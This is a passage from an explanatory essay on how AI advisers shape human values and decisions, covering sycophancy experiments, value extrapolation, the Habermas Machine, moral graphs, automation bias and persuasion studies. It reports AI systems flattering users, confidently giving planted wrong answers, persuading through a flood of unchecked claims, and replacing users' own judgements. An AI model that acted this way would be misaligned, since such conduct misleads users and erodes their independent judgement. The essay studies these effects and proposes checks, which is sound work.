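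The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The critical chatbot may have talked some people into apologising when they had done nothing wrong. This is a particular concern in the live chat, where nobody had independently judged who was at fault. The experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether the effects lasted or whether anyone repaired a relationship. They show that users' ratings are a poor guide for training an adviser on values, because people gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to reconsider.

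### What developers ask of their assistants

Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, instruct their assistants in written rules not to flatter people. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, also prohibited the models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. On ethical questions, the assistant should generally describe the main positions fairly without choosing one. The exception is grave violations of human rights, which the assistant should plainly call wrong. This exception works somewhat like Giubilini and Savulescu's moral filters.

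Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 to describe the character it wants Claude to have, asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves by offering balanced perspectives, being wary of promoting its own views and encouraging independent thinking. One reason is that a slight push repeated across millions of conversations could affect a whole society. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. As a test for manipulation, it says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them.

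Neither document requires an assistant to keep quiet about a flaw in Ruth's reasoning. Deciding what counts as neutral is harder. When Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. If Ruth announces that her father is moving on Monday and the assistant helps her write a packing list, she may conclude that it agrees with the move. To avoid taking sides, the assistant may therefore have to mention her father's point of view unprompted.

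A model may not follow its company's rules. Cheng and colleagues tested models from both companies, but these models predate Anthropic's constitution. Forethought proposes public tests that would compare AI systems for bias, sycophancy and manipulation, so that people could choose an adviser by its behaviour.

### Telling a discovery from a drift

Suppose after a month of conversations with an assistant, Ruth no longer thinks her father's safety should come first. She may have discovered what she cared about all along, or the assistant may have gradually talked her into a new view. Krügel and colleagues found that people are bad at judging whether they would have changed their minds without the assistant, so Ruth can't settle this by asking herself. Several other tests could help, though none is conclusive.

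A person whose values have changed after consulting an AI adviser can test the change by hearing the best case for her old view, preferably from someone who holds it. If she can explain why that case no longer convinces her, the change probably rests on reasons she understands. If she switches back at once, the change may have depended on hearing only one side. But a very persuasive opponent can also talk her out of a sound view, so the two cases should be about equally well argued.

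Ruth can also wait a week without using the assistant. If her view disappears in that time, the mood of the conversations probably contributed to it. A view that lasts is weaker evidence that the conversations didn't influence her, because people can hold an induced belief for years, especially once they have acted on it. If her father has already moved and she has sold his house, she will have a strong motive to keep believing she was right.

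A third test is whether she still holds her new view after learning exactly how the assistant influenced her. A label saying "AI-generated" isn't enough, since knowing the source didn't protect participants in the experiments. She would need to know, for example, that the developer had trained the assistant on users' approval, or that it had asked nine questions about her father's independence and one about his falls. She could then consider the questions it had left out.

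She could also start again with a different adviser or opening question. Researchers can test the effect of the opening question on a larger scale by assigning it at random. Suppose 100 people in Ruth's position are first asked what the parent would lose by moving, and 35 of them choose the care home. Another 100 are first asked about the parent lying undiscovered after a fall, and 60 choose it. The opening question alone has then changed the result by about 25 people in every 100. Researchers can't tell which people it influenced, but they can show that the assistant's questions are less neutral than they seem.

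These tests assume that Ruth already had a value to discover. If she had never settled how to weigh her father's safety against his wishes, there is no earlier value to compare with the new one. The tests can then show only whether she stands by her view when she knows how she came to hold it. Her beliefs about other people are easier to check. If she changed her mind because she came to think her father would rather risk another fall than leave his garden, she can ask him whether that is true.

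## AI systems that work out the values of groups

A government can't find out what millions of people would value after careful thought just by asking them, because most of them haven't done the thinking. Some researchers want an AI system to predict where that thinking would lead. Others want people to do it themselves, while the system asks questions, drafts text and combines the answers. In both approaches, software turns many people's views into one result, and how it does so could determine what that result is.

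### Predicting what humanity would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for predicting what people would want. It starts from an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity and to everything that might change people's minds. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had grown up together.

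Yudkowsky meant a superintelligent system to work this out from models of people's minds and then act on it, so his machine is not an adviser. An oracle could in principle make the same prediction and only report it. His paper doesn't explain how to build either, and describes the central calculation as "something complicated". It does name three ways in which a prediction can be weak:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable a volition is, for example if Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
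- *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself. Fred might reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. Fred would readily agree with a short-distance prediction but find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

The system would weigh how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. It would also need more agreement to pursue a particular future than to prevent one. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with them. If people's volitions were too chaotic to predict, the system should call a programmer or shut down.

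Yudkowsky saw this as a starting point. Humanity's volition might first choose a better procedure, or no such system at all. But the programmers would still have to choose the first procedure, and he accepted that different starting points might lead to different stable results.

### Ideal advisers and their critics

Philosophers had already used imaginary, better-informed people to define what is good. Firth used an ideal observer to define morality in general. Peter Railton similarly defined a person's good as what that person would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about his situation and made no errors of reasoning. The definition uses what the informed person would want for his actual self because a fully informed person has no use for a guidebook, but would want his ignorant self to read one. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critique of such theories, calls this better-informed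 self the "Ideal Advisor".

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable because some lives may be impossible to judge without living them. An ideal adviser comparing life as a monk with life as a soldier might therefore have to live both. If she lived as a soldier first, her memories would affect her experience of the monastery, and the opposite order might lead to a different preference. Erasing her memory between the two would remove this effect, but she could not then remember both lives to compare them.

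Murphy (1999) quotes another of Sobel's points, that idealising removes limitations which help shape how we value things. A person with unlimited time, for example, might not care about an evening with an old friend the way a mortal does.

Rosati (1995), whose paper Norlin reviewed, argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. An adviser that has learned what every possible life is like may have changed so much that it no longer shares her concerns. She could then reasonably ask why its wishes should have any authority over her.

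Joe Carlsmith had treated a theory of this kind as his best guess about ethics. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he describes three problems with it: circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. If different idealising procedures give different answers, someone has to choose one, and asking the idealised self to choose assumes we already know which self to ask. People who wait to discover how such a procedure would change them also avoid deciding what to become. Carlsmith concludes that actual people can choose how much authority to give the results.

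Yudkowsky partly agrees. He thinks that if Fred hears the argument and still disagrees, another human should accept that, and he distrusts politicians who claim to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He makes an exception for very powerful machines, because a machine that granted a fatal wish after a warning would be little better than a murder weapon. This is a good argument for using a prediction to block an irreversible disaster, but a much weaker one for imposing a way of life that people reject.

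He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But he pointed out that someone from 1800 would find much of the year 2000 horrifying, including some of its moral progress, so the judge's disgust would not show that the prediction was wrong.

### From private opinions to a group statement

The Habermas Machine leaves the reflection to real people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system acts as a mediator who hears each person in private. A group of about five people might discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16 as follows:

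1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. Under this rule, near-identical drafts don't split the vote.
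5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's first statement.
6. Each person privately criticises that statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised versions, which the participants rank. They then choose between the first statement and the best revision.

The researchers trained the system on opinions and ratings from 2,473 people. In one test with 439 participants in 75 groups, one member of each group acted as a mediator and wrote a competing statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had training and a financial incentive but were not professionals, and the test did not include the criticism stage. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

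The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. People might favour a revision merely because they had worked for it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine drafted some of the statements without using the criticisms. Participants still preferred the statements that used their criticisms.

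Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of people on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals one person switching in every fifth discussion. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

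Another 372 people read one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. The group statement therefore seems to matter, but an AI may not need to write it, because in an exploratory analysis participants converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won.

The researchers also measured where each text stood between "agree" and "disagree". People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

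200 people representative of the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions. For instance, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

One explanation is that the machine's statements leaned that way. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how the statements leaned and how a group's views changed, but their test covered only about 125 group discussions and could have missed a small effect. The test also measured which side a statement favoured, not which reasons it included or left out.

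### Criticism and larger groups

*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the experiments, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democracy. People using the Habermas Machine never speak to one another. This protects shy people and unpopular opinions, but neighbours who must carry out a decision together may need trust as well as an agreed text.

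A later essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, examines how the Habermas Machine might work outside experiments. It cites a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues in which participants rated discussions run by an automated moderator about as highly as those run by people. That moderator managed conversations but did not write group statements, so the result doesn't show that the Habermas Machine would work equally well in public use. High ratings also don't show that a discussion led to a good decision. The machine can't check facts, so if all five participants are misinformed, their agreed statement may be wrong.

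The essay also warns that a statement meant to please thousands of people could become bland. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where an idea disappeared. But if one person at each table is worried about wheelchair access, and every table's statement leaves this out as a minor point, a concern shared by 100 people will be lost before the statements are combined.

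### Asking which value is wiser

Moral graph elicitation is a method for identifying the values behind people's opinions. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman designed it to produce a target for training language models (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024). Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as something a person looks for when making a choice and cares about for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion needs it to be open, but wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation better reflects their values.

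In their trial, 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when answering.

A participant might begin with "Abortion is murder". The interviewer would ask what good thing that rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admire would notice in that situation. The interviewer then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. One criterion from the interviews was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more life experience. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

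In the next stage, participants compared values. Each participant read three stories, written by GPT-4, about a person who moves from one value to another. They then said whether the person had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what really mattered about the old one or balanced it with other concerns. If most agreed, the system drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

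Klingefjord and colleagues identified the leading values using PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages. It passes support along the arrows from each value to the one judged wiser. Suppose ten people judge that honesty with tact is wiser than bluntness, and ten others judge that helping someone reach their own view is wiser than honesty with tact. Helping someone reach their own view then gains support from both groups, although the first ten people never considered it. This assumes that they would have agreed with the second group's judgment.

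About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. Among people who had considered an abortion, the value expressed most often was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without choosing experts in advance, but the evidence is weak because it covers only one value on one question.

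The surveys measured satisfaction with the process, not whether the winning values were wise. The researchers had not yet tested a model trained on the graph. The agreement may also be narrower than it looks, because people who disagree about abortion law can still agree on how a chatbot should talk to a frightened girl. The researchers accept that some conflicts are about power and have no balancing value, and they left about 4% of cases unresolved.

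### Where the system could settle the outcome unseen

Klingefjord and colleagues object that coherent extrapolated volition treats people as black boxes, whereas other people can inspect a moral graph and trace each value to those who expressed it. But being able to inspect the result doesn't reveal every choice that led to it. The table lists the steps where the software has the most discretion, with checks for them. Most of these checks would be additions to the original designs.

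| Step | What the system could decide | How participants could check |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition: predicting reflection | Which facts, arguments and experiences change people's minds, and in what order | Compare several procedures, and ask people about the predictions they can understand |
| Habermas Machine: drafting | Which compromises and reasons appear at all | Add drafts written by participants or by another model |
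| Habermas Machine: predicting rankings | Which drafts people get to see | Show people their predicted rankings, and put some rejected drafts to a vote |
| Moral graph: interviewing | How a person's value is worded | Edit the card, then repeat the interview with a different system |
| Moral graph: merging similar cards | Whether two people hold the same value | Show the merged card to everyone whose card it replaced |
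| Moral graph: writing stories | Which value seems wiser | Test a story that goes in the opposite direction |

The predicted ranking is the most important step to check in the Habermas Machine. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that, in experiments that removed parts of the system, this simulated election contributed most to producing statements people liked. It also removes most of the drafts. If a group sees four statements, the system has rejected 60 others based on its predictions of how members would vote.

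Suppose two drafts lead, and three of the five participants would prefer the first. If the model wrongly predicts that one of those three prefers the second, the second draft wins the simulated election. The participants' real vote can't correct the error, because the first draft isn't on the ballot. The essay warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them.

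Organisers could also add one rejected draft, chosen at random and unlabelled, to each group's ballot. If rejected drafts won about as often as selected ones, the predictions would be adding little. If they won mainly in groups with many second-language speakers, the model would probably be predicting those people's preferences poorly. This check can't reveal a compromise that the system never drafted, so participants also need a way to propose their own.

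The voting rule can also determine the outcome, but it is easier to inspect. Suppose five people rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of ten, and another 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. A rule that picks the highest total selects the first statement, while a rule that picks the best result for the least satisfied person selects the second. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine tried both kinds of rule. Organisers can publish the rule and let participants approve it before anyone knows which statement will win.

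The greatest risk to the moral graph comes from its stories, which GPT-4 wrote to make each change in values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. To test for this, researchers could show half the participants a story about someone moving from value A to value B, and the other half an equally well-written story about moving from B to A. If 70% of the first half and 30% of the second say the person became wiser, participants probably do prefer B. If 70% of both halves say this, the arrow between A and B reflects only which story GPT-4 wrote.

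Extrapolated volition is the hardest to check because the reflection it predicts never takes place. People can judge a short-distance prediction once someone explains it, as Fred could by opening box B. They can't judge a long-distance prediction because they would not understand it. If several procedures gave the same answer, that would provide some reassurance, although they might share a mistake. If they gave different answers, whoever chose between them would be deciding what humanity wants.

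## How advice comes to decide, and what keeps people judging it

An adviser can settle a decision without having any authority over it. If the person who formally decides almost always accepts a system's recommendation, the system is the *de facto decision-maker*, because its output determines the outcome in practice. This can happen to a group that adopts a machine's draft or to someone thinking through their own values, but the clearest example is an office where one employee reviews hundreds of similar recommendations.

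### From recommendation to routine

Suppose a travel insurer buys a system that reads each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. A claims handler makes the decision and can overrule any recommendation.

A claims reviewer's screen shows a short summary, a recommendation and two buttons. Before the system arrived, she sometimes asked a traveller for a missing receipt or paid part of a claim. She can still do either, but neither has a button, so she has to think of them herself. If the summary leaves out a cancelled flight, the cancellation probably won't affect the outcome. A definite recommendation may also remove useful doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy.

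Checking a recommendation also takes longer than accepting it, since she needs ten minutes to read a file and a few seconds to click a button. With 60 claims a day, reading every file would take ten hours, so she has to accept some recommendations without reading the files. Because the system is usually right, this is a reasonable use of her time. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews research reporting that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. The system would then have the most influence over the most complicated claims.

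The insurer next requires handlers to give a written reason when they depart from a recommendation, but not when they agree with one. This also makes handlers easier to blame for overriding a correct refusal than for accepting a wrong one, because an override is recorded with their name and reasoning, while most of their colleagues would have accepted the refusal too. A handler who thinks the system is probably wrong may still follow its recommendation rather than write a justification.

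Finally, people lose skills they don't use. After two years she has assessed few claims from scratch, and her newest colleagues have never assessed one. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. Calculators and spreadsheets had saved time without a similar loss, perhaps because they left the reasoning to the student. Failing to learn a skill is different from losing one, but there are signs of the same problem in medicine. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it.

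A handler who is out of practice takes longer to check a file and has less reason to trust her own conclusion, so she accepts more recommendations and gets even less practice. Even an honest adviser that has no goals and doesn't try to steer anyone could end up making the insurer's decisions this way.

### How a review can lower accuracy

Suppose the system is right about 900 of 1,000 claims, and the handler overrides 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 27 of the 900 right ones. Since each claim has only two possible answers, every override either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

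| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Handler accepts | 873 | 80 |
| Handler overrides | 27 | 20 |

After her review, 893 claims have the right outcome (873 + 20), seven fewer than if she had accepted every recommendation. She has changed 47 outcomes, or 4.7%. The insurer can truthfully say that a person decided every claim, although 95.3% of the outcomes match the system's recommendations.

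The handler isn't careless or guessing. She overrides 20% of wrong recommendations and only 3% of right ones, so an error is nearly seven times as likely to draw an override. But there are nine times as many right recommendations for her to spoil. If the system's accuracy is *a*, and she overrides a share *w* of its wrong answers and a share *r* of its right ones, her review raises accuracy only when

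*w*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

For a system that is 90% accurate, *w* must be more than nine times *r*, and for one that is 99% accurate, more than 99 times *r*. A handler who keeps the same habits while the system improves will therefore harm its accuracy more and more. But the margin in this example is small. If she caught eight more errors without overturning any more right answers, 901 claims would have the right outcome.

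### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers who study how people work with machines first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. *Over-reliance* means following a system's advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement or a check would have done better, so a person who follows good advice without checking it is not over-relying.

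*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

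Shaw and Nave studied the same behaviour with chatbots, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, when told that a pen and a notebook cost £1.10 together and that the notebook costs £1 more than the pen, many people say the pen costs 10p, but it costs 5p. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to answer some puzzles correctly and to confidently give the obvious wrong answer to others.

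People consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. People with the assistant were also 11.7 percentage points more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

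Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% overstates the assistant's effect, because people working alone also got most of these puzzles wrong, many of them probably with the same tempting answer. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Training gives only limited protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted serious errors into the other group's. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, and those with the flawed version scored significantly lower, according to NEJM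 Clinician. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

These experiments deliberately used far more wrong advice than a good system would give, so they show how people respond to errors but not how often over-reliance does harm in practice. Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by specialists with and without a chatbot's assessment of their patients. A program used to distinguish the two sets did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The specialists were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale, though a few important decisions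 could have changed without affecting the overall pattern.

### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Combinations did worst on decisions and showed more promise in creative work. According to MIT Sloan's summary, they also did better where people alone were more accurate than the AI. In a test of spotting fake reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and giving the final decision to less accurate people made the results worse (Clark, 2024, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*).

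Advice can still improve a person's decisions when the person and the system together do worse than the better of the two alone. For example, someone who would score 60% alone might score 70% with help from a system that scores 80%. The experiments also predate current models. Because later systems are more accurate, people who ignore their advice miss more good advice.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who had the model may have dismissed its correct answers or asked questions that didn't bring them out. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial on treatment decisions,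 physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded each change of mind, so their data show both errors. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 exam-style questions. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply the following breakdown of the 736 decisions.

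| Physician's first answer | System's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The system was right in 644 of the decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer. They kept 31 right answers after seeing wrong advice, but they also kept 61 wrong answers after seeing the right one. These were exam questions with one known answer and no patient present. A physician in a clinic would more often have information that the system lacked.

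Following advice helps most when the adviser is very accurate or time is short. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI assistance for reading lung tissue in which the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. With its help, pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses they had got wrong without it. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, the accuracy of those who rarely used the assistant fell from 51.5% to 34.0%. Regular users still solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which the assistant was right, but only 12.1% of those on which it was wrong.

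### Handing over personal decisions

Some people also let an AI make decisions about their private lives, though nobody makes them accept its advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. To protect privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

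Severe risks were rare. The most common was a severe risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software.

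In one recurring pattern, a user asks what to say to a partner, the AI writes the complete message, and the user sends it and comes back for the next one. Some users later regretted this and said of the messages, "it wasn't me". Users usually asked for these scripts and verdicts and rarely pushed back. Signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of the conversations studied, and signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since a person who regrets a message has no reason to return and tell the chatbot.

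Sharma and colleagues don't treat all deference or loss of skill as harmful. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where they want. Losing a skill matters when people need it to see their situation accurately or act on what they value. Deciding what to say to a partner is closer to that kind of skill than navigating is.

Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the earlier findings on flattery. Ratings were also above average when someone had adopted a false belief, but low when someone had acted against their values. This may be because people can notice a message they regret but won't complain about a false belief they still hold.

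Such conversations made up a larger share of those with user ratings in late 2025 than in late 2024. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Their rates are also approximate. Claude's classifications were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

### Advisers that argue

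An adviser gains further influence when it can argue for its recommendation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. In a separate test, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 14.7p more than professional fundraisers did.

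The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. People mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

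Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading matters less when someone decides straight after the conversation, as the claims handler does when she clicks the button. However, the AI in these experiments was instructed to persuade, which an adviser normally isn't. The results therefore show what an adviser could do if its training or its owner gave it a reason to push for one answer.

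### Judging before seeing the advice

An obvious remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the system's, which gives them something to compare it with and keeps them in practice. Chanda and colleagues had all their physicians do this, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the system contradicted with a wrong one. Committing first may also have made the physicians keep some of their 61 uncorrected mistakes. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether committing first helped physicians keep right answers or made them keep wrong ones.

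*AI Consilium* (Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone. So far, the case for having people judge first rests more on preserving their skills than on improving decisions. If the handler has to judge each claim before seeing the recommendation, she again spends ten minutes on each file, and the insurer loses most of what it paid for.

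*Cognitive forcing* uses small interruptions to make people think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested it on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask to see it.

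| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, though they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. It didn't raise overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy on questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%, probably because the extra scrutiny led people to reject some good suggestions. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find most frustrating. Employers who adopt these designs will have to stop staff from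 clicking through them.

A forcing step is therefore worth using mainly where wrong advice does far more damage than rejected good advice. It may also help some people more than others. When Buçinca and colleagues counted only fully correct replacements, the step clearly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking to deal with wrong suggestions, but its benefit for everyone else was uncertain.

### Explanations, sources and confidence

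Explanations often make all advice more convincing, although they are meant to help people tell good advice from bad. *AI Consilium* describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing the clinicians visual explanations didn't remove the harm. In another study it covers, explanations with significant errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

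Sources have a similar effect. When the system in Chanda and colleagues' experiment was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34.0% if they didn't. When the system was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These last groups are small, and the researchers didn't assign sources at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

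Sources were still useful on the whole, because the system was right more often when they supported its answer. But they can mislead readers when a passage looks relevant and doesn't establish the conclusion. Checking for this takes time and expertise, so a link alone doesn't make it much easier. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest keeping explanations short as another precaution. Limiting the speed and length of the AI's responses reduced its effect on opinions by 4.2 points, but people also felt that they learned less.

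Another approach is to show how confident the system is. Researchers in Lahore designed a trial, listed on DecenTrialz as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, that reminds doctors of a chatbot's usual accuracy and colour-codes its confidence in each case. The insurer example shows why this could help. Suppose the system marks 200 of its 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and these contain 70 of its 100 errors. If the handler reviews only those 200, with the same override rates as before, she corrects 14 errors and wrongly overrides about four correct recommendations. The number of correct decisions rises from 900 to about 910. She also has 800 fewer files to read, but she misses the 30 errors that the system made with confidence.

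A system can also withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding answers reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives, cases where people miss a real problem. People may take a missing answer as a sign that nothing is wrong. For a disease that is dangerous to miss, the extra missed cases could outweigh the benefit.

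### Critics and planted errors

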